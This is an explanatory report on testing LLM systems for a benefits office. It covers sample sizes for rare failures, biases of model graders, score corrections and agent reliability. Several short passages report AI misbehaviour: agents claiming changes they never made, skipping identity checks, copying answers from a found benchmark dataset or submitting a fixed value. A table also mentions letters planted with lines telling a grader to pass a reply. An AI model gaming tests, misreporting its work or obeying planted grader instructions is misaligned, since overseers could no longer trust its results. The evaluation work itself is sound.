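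All of this assumes the letters are independent. If an advice charity gives its clients a standard letter to fill in, ten completed copies provide much less evidence than ten letters written separately. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of cases in each family of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a family. With ten letters to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 299 letters then count as about 157 independent ones, which supports a miss rate below 1.9% rather than 1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but it gives a fair idea of how much similar letters weaken the result.

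The sorter can also pass overall while working badly for one group of people. Suppose 60 of the month's 400 urgent letters are handwritten, and the sorter misses three of those and no others. Its overall miss rate is 0.75%, which is within the limit, but its miss rate for handwritten letters is 5%. The office should report separate results for groups such as handwritten letters and letters in poor English, along with the number of letters behind each figure. A test with 299 urgent letters would include about 45 handwritten ones. Even if the sorter missed none of them, the result would support only the claim that its miss rate for handwritten letters is below 6.4%.

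Supporting a 1% limit on the miss rate for every group would take 299 urgent letters from each. IMDA describes an additional check in which the tester changes one attribute of a case and sees whether the result changes. The office could type out a handwritten letter, or rewrite a fluent one in broken English, and check that the flag stays the same. This doesn't give a miss rate, but it can expose a difference in treatment with only a few dozen letters.

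### Finding enough urgent letters

Only 2% of letters are urgent, so finding 299 urgent ones by random sampling means reading about 14,950 letters, or three weeks' post. At five minutes each, one reading takes about 1,250 hours, and the second caseworker's reading doubles that. Before the launch, clerks have to read every letter anyway, so the first reading can be part of their normal work and only the second adds hours.

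A test set built by searching the archive for words such as "eviction", "bailiff" and "no food" can leave out urgent letters that are worded differently, such as one from a mother who writes that she is watering down the baby's milk. Suppose the search finds 320 of the month's 400 urgent letters, and the sorter catches all 320 but misses 8 of the other 80, because unusual wording is hard for it too. Its true miss rate is 8 in 400, or 2%, which is twice the limit. Yet it would pass any test made from the letters that the search found, however many the office used.

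Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one population of cases sets no upper limit on failures in another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. A test set made from letters that clerks flagged in past years has a milder form of the same fault, because it leaves out the letters they overlooked.

The office could try to fix the shortcut by reading all the letters the search found and a random sample of the rest, but this would save almost no reading. If all the misses are among the 80 letters the search overlooked, an overall miss rate of 1% means 4 misses in those 80, or 5%. To rule that out, the office would have to check 59 of the 80 and find no misses. If the search picked out 1,000 letters, the 80 are scattered among the remaining 19,000, and the office would have to read about 14,000 of those to find 59.

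A cleverer search can't avoid this problem without assuming where the misses are. At the limit, one in every 5,000 letters received is a missed urgent letter, and by the rule of three it takes about 15,000 randomly chosen letters to show that misses are rarer than that. The search is still a good way to find mistakes early, while staff are working on the instructions, but its results don't belong in the estimate of the miss rate.

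### Fixed questions and the population behind them

The rates of more common errors are easier to estimate precisely, but it still matters whether a score describes the test letters or all letters like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates are often nearly equal, but their error bars differ.

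Suppose the office runs 1,000 random letters through the sorter. The sorter puts 940 of them in the right queue every time and gets each of the other 60 right on half of its runs, so its average accuracy is 97%. For these 1,000 letters, the only uncertainty comes from those 60, and a single run gives 97% plus or minus about 0.8 percentage points. For all letters of this kind, the margin rises to about 1.1 points, because another sample might have contained 50 difficult letters or 70.

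Repeating the test shrinks only part of this. With *n* letters and *k* runs of each, the variance of the average is

σ²_between / *n* + σ²_within / (*nk*)

where the first term comes from differences between letters and the second from variation on the same letter. Benchmark accuracy involves only the second term. Ten runs of each letter cut its margin from 0.8 points to 0.2, but the margin for generalized accuracy falls only from 1.1 to 0.8. To get much further, the office needs more letters.

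According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions gives valid error bars for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Someone who reports the narrower benchmark error bars but makes claims about letters in general is overclaiming. Two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without differing significantly on the population the questions were drawn from.

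Keller and colleagues propose a *generalised linear mixed model* (GLMM), a statistical method that other fields have long used. In a simple form, it treats the chance π that a model answers a question correctly as the result of the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

ln(π / (1 − π)) = *a* − *d*

A model with an ability of 4 answers a question of difficulty 0 correctly 98% of the time and one of difficulty 3 about 73% of the time. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a population, which lets it estimate accuracy on questions outside the test.

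The researchers tried this on simulated data and on results from 22 leading LLMs on three benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were close to simple averages, but the error bars for generalized accuracy were narrower. The method also revealed differences between tasks with similar average scores. A set of models scored about 83% both on reading small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid, but they were more likely to change their answers to the same question from run to run when judging arguments. Their answers about tables were steadier, though some of those questions were much harder for them than others. In a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so the office should not rely on its caseworkers to predict which letters the sorter will get wrong.

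The narrower error bars depend on extra assumptions about the questions, only some of which can be checked against the data. An office testing one sorter gains little from a GLMM and can use a simple average over a random sample. A GLMM is more useful when there are several models and kinds of letter to compare. It can't correct for a biased sample, because its results describe the population the questions came from.

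### Failures too rare to test for

Under the rule of three, the number of clean cases needed rises sharply as the limit gets stricter. The figures below apply Kaur's numbers to the benefits office.

| Limit on missed urgent letters | Urgent letters needed, with no miss | Letters to read | Time for them to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 14,950 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 150,000 | 7 to 8 months |
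| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 1.5 million | 6 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 15 million | 62 years |

Engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software such as flight controls, which typically had to have a chance of failure no higher than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testing such a system until it failed once would take more than a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

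Finding and fixing bugs is not a practical way to meet the requirement, because the last bugs are the rarest. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after they removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in the same year. If testers start with no idea of the failure rate, a run of any length without failures gives them only about an even chance that the next run of the same length will also have none. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes scientifically justifiable levels of reliability as "relatively modest".

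Butler and Finelli also assumed that the chance of failure per input stays constant, and noted that the problem is harder if it doesn't. A benefits office could not keep conditions constant for 62 years, or even six, because the benefit rules, the letters and the model would all change.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that seldom receive an input but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a month needs only 16 days of testing. The exception does not cover the letter sorter, even though an LLM can sort letters far faster than they arrive, because, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, somebody has to establish whether each answer is right. Here that is a caseworker, who needs five minutes a letter. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued against abandoning quantification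 altogether, since engineers can put a figure on reliability in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, did not expect this to be practical everywhere.

Testers can save effort by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this, based on the observation that LLM failures follow patterns. The method saved effort on school mathematics problems that software can generate from templates. Desperate letters and their right answers are harder to generate, and the office would first have to find out which letters the model is likely to get wrong.

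Kaur shows that a skilled attack can also provide a lot of evidence from few attempts. Suppose an expert's attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It could take about 4,400 passed prompts from a fixed list to provide the same evidence, if an unsafe system failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe one on 1 in 2,000. These rates are illustrative. To use the method, testers would have to measure the real rates on systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

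Most office work doesn't need a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000, and the clerks who sort the letters now almost certainly don't achieve one. *Evaluation Blindness* proposes setting a "failure budget" for each use, a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests in which a critical failure counts three times as much as a medium one. A system that makes credit decisions and an internal search tool would get different budgets even if they ran on the same model. Testing works well at failure rates of around 1%. Kaur calculates that 520 test cases without a failure support the claim that the rate is below 0.57%, and criticises the view that such tests are close to worthless.

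This reply covers misdirected letters, and probably missed urgent ones, but not everything that can go wrong in an office. At 240,000 letters a year, a failure that happens once in 100,000 letters happens two or three times a year. That would be far too often if the failure were sending a woman's new address to the partner she had fled. The office could never run enough tests to rule out that failure, but it can prevent it by giving the sorter no way to send anything.

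## Judging whether each output is right

A program can grade the letter sorter by comparing each queue and flag it assigns with the caseworkers' answers. Suppose the office adds a second system, which extracts dates and sums of money from each letter, summarises it, and drafts a reply for a caseworker to correct and send. Two good summaries of the same letter may have hardly a sentence in common, so comparing a summary with a reference summary won't show whether it is right.

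### Rules, experts and model graders

A fixed rule in ordinary code is the cheapest way to check an output. It runs in milliseconds and gives the same result every time. It can confirm that the weekly arrears add up to the stated total, or that a passage of guidance cited in a reply exists, but not that the passage supports the advice.

A caseworker can judge whether a draft is right, but at five minutes a draft, checking 1,000 drafts takes about 83 hours. Experts also make mistakes. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that, in every language tested, people relied too much on outputs worded with certainty.

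A *model grader* is a language model that marks another model's outputs (a practice also called LLM-as-a-judge). It receives the letter, the draft and the marking criteria, and returns a verdict. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), comparing two answers cost about $0.001 to $0.015, so 1,000 comparisons would cost about $1 to $15. A grader can assess meaning, which a rule can't, but it has biases and may overlook the same things as the model it marks.

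| Output | What a rule can check | Who judges the rest | What may still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue label | Whether it matches the answer key | Nobody | Mistakes in the key |
| Extracted date or sum | Whether it matches the key or, without a key, whether it appears in the letter | A caseworker, if the letter is unclear | Without a key, last year's arrears instead of this year's |
| Summary | Whether its dates and sums appear in the letter | A model grader checks each statement against the letter, and caseworkers look for omissions in a sample | Omissions outside the sample |
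| Drafted reply | Whether the guidance it cites exists | Caseworkers, with a model grader to find likely failures | Wrong advice in a fluent reply |

This division largely follows *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), a position paper based on experience with LLM systems in financial institutions. For structured tasks, it recommends rules. For open-ended text, it recommends expert review, marking criteria or a controlled model grader.

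### Writing the marking criteria

"Is this reply helpful?" is a poor criterion, because two caseworkers can read the same reply, notice the same things and still answer differently. A good criterion asks about something a marker can point to. For the drafted replies, the office might ask:

1. Does the reply answer every question the writer asked?
2. Does current guidance support each statement about what the writer can claim?
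3. If the writer disputes a decision, does the reply give the right deadline for an appeal?
4. Does the reply avoid promising a payment?

Each question needs a yes-or-no answer and examples of a narrow pass and a narrow fail. A "no" to any of the last three should fail the whole reply. If the office averaged marks out of five instead, a reply with the wrong deadline could score 1 for accuracy, 5 each for tone, clarity and completeness, and 4 overall. Markers also use numerical scales differently, and Payzun and colleagues warn that one marker's 4 may be another's 2.

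Vague criteria don't help model graders much either. Soumik had five graders score general qualities, such as relevance and clarity, from 1 to 5. On ordinary comparisons, this changed their agreement with people by at most about two percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised one grader's agreement from 58% to 65% but made little difference to most of the others. Soumik did not test criteria as specific as the office's.

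### Measuring agreement and settling disputes

Two caseworkers should try out the criteria on the same drafts, without seeing each other's marks. Suppose they mark 200 summaries. Both pass 160, both fail 16, and each passes 12 that the other fails. They agree on 176, or 88%, which sounds good. But each of them passes 86% of the summaries, so random marking in those proportions would produce agreement 0.86² + 0.14² = 75.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the office also used for its urgency labels, allows for this:

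κ = (0.88 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) ≈ 0.50

The weakness is in the failures. At least one caseworker failed 40 of the summaries, but they agreed on only 16 of those.

Raw agreement also makes model graders look better than they are. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 graders with human markers. On MT-Bench, a benchmark for judging which of two chatbot answers is better, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, because with three equally common verdicts (first, second or tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% leaves out cases that people marked as ties, while the kappa appears to include them. The office should calculate both figures on the same cases.

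It should also choose its grader by testing candidates on its own drafts, because a model's rank can change from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench but close to last on a benchmark of objectively right and wrong answers.

How to settle a dispute depends on its cause. If the caseworkers disagree about a fact, such as the deadline for an appeal, they can look it up. If a criterion is ambiguous, they should rewrite it, add the disputed draft as an example, and re-mark the drafts it affects. If they still disagree, a senior caseworker can decide. The office should keep both original marks rather than average them, which would hide the dispute. Keeping both also lets the office count how many results depend on one person's judgement.

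### What sways a model grader

**Order.** In many evaluations, a grader chooses between two answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested graders from four families of older, freely downloadable models. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. Many newer models do much better. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also one of the most repeatable graders, so repeatability is not evidence that a grader is fair.

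The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. But in Soumik's tests on cases with one clearly better answer, this lowered the accuracy of three of the five graders by 6.5 to 11 points, because it turned right verdicts into ties. The office can avoid the problem by having the grader mark one draft at a time.

Models used as graders may favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher, though some of the longer answers may have been better. Soumik separated length from quality by padding answers without adding facts. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded version 44 percentage points more often than the short one,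 while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the short one 12 points more often. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders.

With results this varied, the office should pad some of its own drafts and see whether they pass more often. It can also use a rule to enforce a length limit. The effect of layout is easier to deal with, because removing the formatting before grading eliminates it. Four of Soumik's five graders chose text with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, while two human markers did so 57% of the time.

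In the test with physicians' questions, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders did not know which model had written each answer, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. Without the marking criteria, the average gap was 1.26 places. Physicians had not finished marking the answers, so the study does not show which grader was most accurate.

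Awuni and colleagues found a similar bias towards other models in the grader's family. Their graders never marked their own answers, but they gave answers from another model in their family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than graders from other families gave the same answers. Familiarity is a likely reason, because the graders found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the effect by 61%. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency of this kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. But *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost no such bias in some older Claude models and the opposite bias in Llama 3 8B. Using a grader from a different provider is a simple precaution.

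**Confident tone.** *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that graders reward an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong, but describes the size of the effect only as "variable". Using a human marker helps only partly, because people are also swayed by tone. A better remedy is to have the grader check each factual statement against the letter and the guidance, and give no marks for style. The office can measure the effect by rewriting some wrong drafts in a more confident tone and checking whether more of them pass.

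Payzun and colleagues list 19 pitfalls of model graders, with a remedy for each but no measured sizes. Apart from the biases above, these matter most for the drafted replies:

| Pitfall | How it might appear in the benefits office | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to instructions | Rewording the grader's instructions changes the pass rate | Keep every version and test alternative wordings |
| Poor repeatability | A draft passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday | Fix the grader's version and settings |
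| Specialist subject | The grader misses a fine point of benefits law | Have specialists review its marks |
| Invented reasons | The grader's explanation quotes a sentence that isn't in the letter | Check explanations before relying on them |
| Politeness | A courteous wrong answer beats a blunt right one | Write criteria about substance |
| Persuasive reasoning | The drafting model's reasoning convinces the grader of a wrong answer | Hide that reasoning from the grader |
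| Tuning to the grader | Staff adjust the drafting instructions until everything passes | Change graders and add human spot checks |
| Manipulation | A letter contains a line telling the grader to pass the reply | Attack the grader during testing |
| A single measure | The grader's score replaces all other checks | Keep the rules and the experts |

### Correcting the grader's score

Even without these biases, a grader's mistakes distort the pass rate. Its *sensitivity* is the share of right outputs it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60%, and 800 of 1,000 drafts are right. It passes 784 of the right drafts and 80 of the wrong ones, so the measured pass rate is 86.4%, although only 80% of the drafts are right.

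Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.864 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.464 / 0.58 = 80%. The correction applies only to the total, so it can't identify the 80 wrong drafts that passed.

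To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the office needs experts to mark some of the same drafts. If the grader has marked a very large number, the variance of the corrected rate θ is about

[(1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *q*₁ is the sensitivity, *q*₀ is the specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of right and wrong drafts that experts have marked. With 100 of each, the office's 80% has a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. Lee and colleagues also mention about 200 labels, for an interval less than 10 points wide with a different grader. But the true rate in their example is close to zero, which cuts the interval off on one side. At a true rate of 50%, the same grader and 200 labels would leave a margin of about 9 points either way.

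If 80% of drafts are right, though, the experts have to mark about 500 to find 100 wrong ones. If they mark a random 200 instead, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 6.0 points. The share of those 200 that the experts passed has a margin of 5.5 points, so using this grader with this formula makes the estimate slightly less precise. At a true rate of 80%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity improves on the experts' marks alone only if both are above about 89%. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, and none was good enough for the correction to beat human marking, though one was on an easier benchmark.

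A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same 200 drafts:

true rate ≈ experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on all drafts − grader's pass rate on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's marks track the experts', and falls towards zero if the grader is useless. Here the best λ is about 0.8, which reduces the margin to 4.1 points. Without the grader, the experts would have to mark about 370 drafts to get the same margin.

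Both methods can fail if the grader's error rates change. Suppose the office rewrites its drafting instructions and the wrong replies become more persuasive, so the grader's specificity falls from 60% to 40%. The true rate is still 80%, but the grader now passes 90.4% of drafts. With the old specificity, the first formula gives an estimate of 87%, so the office would report a seven-point improvement even though the true rate had not changed.

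The same problem can reverse a comparison between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But Gemma came out 12.7 points behind on the raw marks from one grader, Mistral Large, and 33 points behind when the first formula was used with the same error rates for both models. The 95% interval excluded zero, so the wrong result looked statistically significant.

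The grader was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by *J*, so a low value magnifies any error. PPI++ with separate expert marks for each model put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and weakening the claim when *J* is low or differs between models. The office would need fresh expert marks whenever it changed the drafting model, the instructions or the grader.

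### One opaque model vouching for another

Nobody can fully explain why the drafting model wrote a sentence, or why the grader passed it. Trusting the grader mainly because other models agree with it is circular, since models often make the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge statements and their opposites, such as the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is more. Up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. Half of the statements in such pairs are false by design, so the figure would be lower for an office whose drafts are mostly right. If two graders wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of wrong outputs, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

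*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two graders that each accept 10% of wrong drafts would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept 4.2%.

In one of the tests, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, choosing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In this example, that would lower the 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving one grader's error rate would lower it to 2.9%. The measured share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. Using a grader from another provider is therefore a reasonable way to reduce favouritism, but it does little to catch errors that the models share.

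Adding more graders doesn't help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine was worth about two independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated. Even a different kind of grader may not solve it, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM graders repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised marking model.

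The office can expose some shared errors without experts by having graders judge contradictory versions of the same reply. If two graders both pass a reply that gives one month to appeal, and both also pass the same reply with six months, they share at least one mistake. But if both pass only the wrong version, their verdicts are consistent and the test misses the error. The test therefore gives a minimum for shared errors and can't show that there are none.

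Caseworkers can check the grader by marking a random sample of drafts without seeing its verdicts. The office can then justify using the grader the same way it justifies using the sorter, by having measured how often it is wrong. Payzun and colleagues call a model grader "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth". Using one is easiest to defend when it has a simpler task than the drafting model, such as checking one statement against one letter, or when caseworkers read whatever it rejects, so that a false alarm takes only five minutes of their time.

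A grader with a specificity of 60% lets through four in ten wrong drafts, which makes it much harder to defend as the only check when an error would be serious. A claimant given the wrong deadline, for example, could lose her right to appeal. A fixed rule that calculates the deadline from the date of the decision would be cheaper and more reliable.

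## Testing multi-step work under repeated runs and changed conditions

The letter sorter and the drafting system only produce text, and a caseworker decides what to do with it. Suppose the office now adds an agent that changes records itself. About 1,000 letters a month do nothing but report a new address, and the agent handles each one in five steps:

1. Find the writer's case.
2. Check the writer's identity by comparing the date of birth and reference number in the letter with those on the case.
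3. Read the new address from the letter.
4. Write the new address to the case record.
5. Put a confirmation letter in the queue for posting.

The agent must pass the letter to a caseworker if the identity check fails, the address is incomplete, or the case has a safety marker, which warns that somebody may be trying to find the claimant.

### Checking the steps as well as the result

Checking whether the case record holds the right address afterwards is better than trusting the agent's closing message, since an agent can report a change it never made. But the record will also be correct if the agent skips the identity check and the letter happens to be genuine. A fraudster could later use the same gap to redirect a claimant's post. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent with this fault, which changes a booking correctly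 but never verifies the caller's identity because the caller has volunteered a booking reference.

To catch such faults, the office needs the *trace*, the record of every step the system took, including tool calls and intermediate results. Ordinary code can check most of it.

| What to check | A fault that leaves the right address on the record | A rule that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | The agent searches by surname and picks the right Mrs Khan by luck | The search must use the reference number |
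| Parameters (the values passed to a tool) | It copies the date of birth from the case instead of the letter, so the identity check always passes | Each value must appear in the letter |
| Permissions | It opens the neighbours' cases while looking for the right one | It may open only the writer's case |
| Order | It writes the new address, then checks identity | The check must come before the change |
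| Escalation | It guesses a missing flat number correctly | A test letter with an incomplete address must end with a caseworker |

The rules should not require one exact sequence, because an agent might reasonably read the new address before it looks up the case. A model grader can also check the traces for problems that no rule covers, although it will miss some.

Traces can also show that an agent reached a right answer by cheating. Kirgis (2025), a research scientist at Princeton, reported examples from an automated analysis of 2,184 traces. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across a benchmark's dataset in a web search and took the answer from it. When asked to reproduce a paper's results, DeepSeek V3 failed to process a file and submitted a fixed value instead.

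### How errors build up

If each of the agent's five steps succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, all five will succeed only 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of the time, which means about 96 mishandled letters a month. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

Real failures are seldom independent. A badly scanned letter may cause trouble at several steps, so failures are concentrated in fewer letters and the overall result is better than the formula predicts. An early mistake can also go unnoticed. If the agent finds the wrong Mrs Khan and the identity check doesn't catch the error, every later step can work correctly on the wrong person's case. But an agent may also notice a mistake and correct it. In Kirgis's analysis, agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution, though those tasks may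 also have been easier.

Rabanser and colleagues list how errors grow over long tasks as an open research question. The office should therefore measure directly how often the whole task succeeds, and use the traces to find the first step that went wrong in each failure. If most failures start with the case search, a better prompt for reading addresses won't help much.

### Running the same task again

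One successful run doesn't show that the agent will succeed on the same letter tomorrow. Two similarly named measures describe what happens over *k* runs. If the chance of success on each run is *p* and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a task with a 90% success rate, pass@8 is over 99.99%, but pass^8 is only 43%. Pass@k is useful when something can pick out a successful attempt, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. The address agent gets only one attempt at each letter, so a high pass@k is little evidence that it will work reliably.

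With only a few runs, raising the observed success rate to the power *k* tends to overestimate pass^k. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, an unbiased estimate is the share of groups of *k* runs, drawn from those *n*, that contain only successes. Four successes in five runs give a pass^2 estimate of 6/10, or 60%, rather than 0.8² = 64%.

For a whole test set, the tester calculates pass^k for each task and averages the results. Suppose Agent A always handles 90 of 100 test letters correctly and always gets the other ten wrong, while Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every letter. Both would mishandle about 100 letters a month, but A's pass^8 is 90% and B's is 43%. A's failures are also much easier to deal with. The office can look at the ten letters, notice that they all come from people in hostels, and send such letters to a caseworker. It can't do this with B's failures because they follow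 no pattern.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

*Consistency* is the degree to which a system gives the same result when it repeats the same task. One reason results vary is that models choose tokens at random. Turning a setting called temperature down to zero removes this random choice, but outputs from hosted models usually still vary.

The reason is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

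In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the main cause of differences between repeated runs is how servers batch requests. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. The rounding in the office's request therefore depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. Many engineers had blamed the order in which a chip's parallel processors finish, but the same multiplication on the same chip gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

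Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in giving Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". This difference hardly matters in an essay, but an agent that generates a different token early on may call a different tool, which can change its later steps.

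The company then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new version was slower. In a test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short outputs, or about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% with a later version of the method.

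Deployers can use this method with an open model they run themselves, but with a hosted model they can use it only if the provider supports it. Repeatable outputs make faults much easier to reproduce and investigate, but they don't make the agent more accurate. If the agent misreads a flat number in a letter, it will misread it every time it processes that letter, and adding one comma to the letter creates a new input that may produce a different result.

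### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how dependable agents are, separately from how often they succeed. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require agents to browse the web, work with files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer, and changes bookings or issues refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

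The agents attempted each task five times at temperature zero. Reasoning models, which don't offer that setting, ran at the provider's defaults. The team then reworded each task five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users, introduced faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls, and changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

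To score outcome consistency, the team took the share of runs that succeeded on each task, *p̂*, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

(2*p̂* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. The score falls to 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and to 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Agent A above would score 1, and Agent B would average about 0.71.

*Calibration* measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate. The team sorted the tasks into bands by confidence and calculated

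1 − Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*s*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

where *n*ᵢ is the number of tasks in a band, *N* is the total number of tasks, *s*ᵢ is the band's success rate and *c*ᵢ is its average confidence. An agent that is 90% confident about every letter and gets 70% right scores 0.8.

*Discrimination* measures whether confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Eight successes and two failures make 16 pairs, so if the success has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the score is 0.75. Random confidence levels would average 0.5. A perfectly calibrated agent can still fail to separate successes from failures. If it is 80% confident about all ten letters and gets eight right, its confidence doesn't show which two are wrong, so the office couldn't use it to decide which cases need a person.

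| Measure | How newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rose steadily on both benchmarks |
| Outcome consistency | Improved little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so |
| Calibration | Improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, but agents remained overconfident on τ-bench |
| Discrimination | Improved somewhat on τ-bench, where most models were still near chance, and stayed flat or got worse on GAIA |
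| Faults and changed formats | Had little effect on most models |
| Reworded instructions | Newer models improved modestly, but some still did much worse after rewording |
| Broken rules on τ-bench | Became rarer, with wrong charges and refunds still the most common |

The team also found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. For example, the address agent might check identity before the change on one run and after it on another.

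The good result on faults may overstate how well the agents handle them. According to the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about a tenth of the faults would remain after all three retries, so the agent would see a failure in about 2% of calls rather than 20%.

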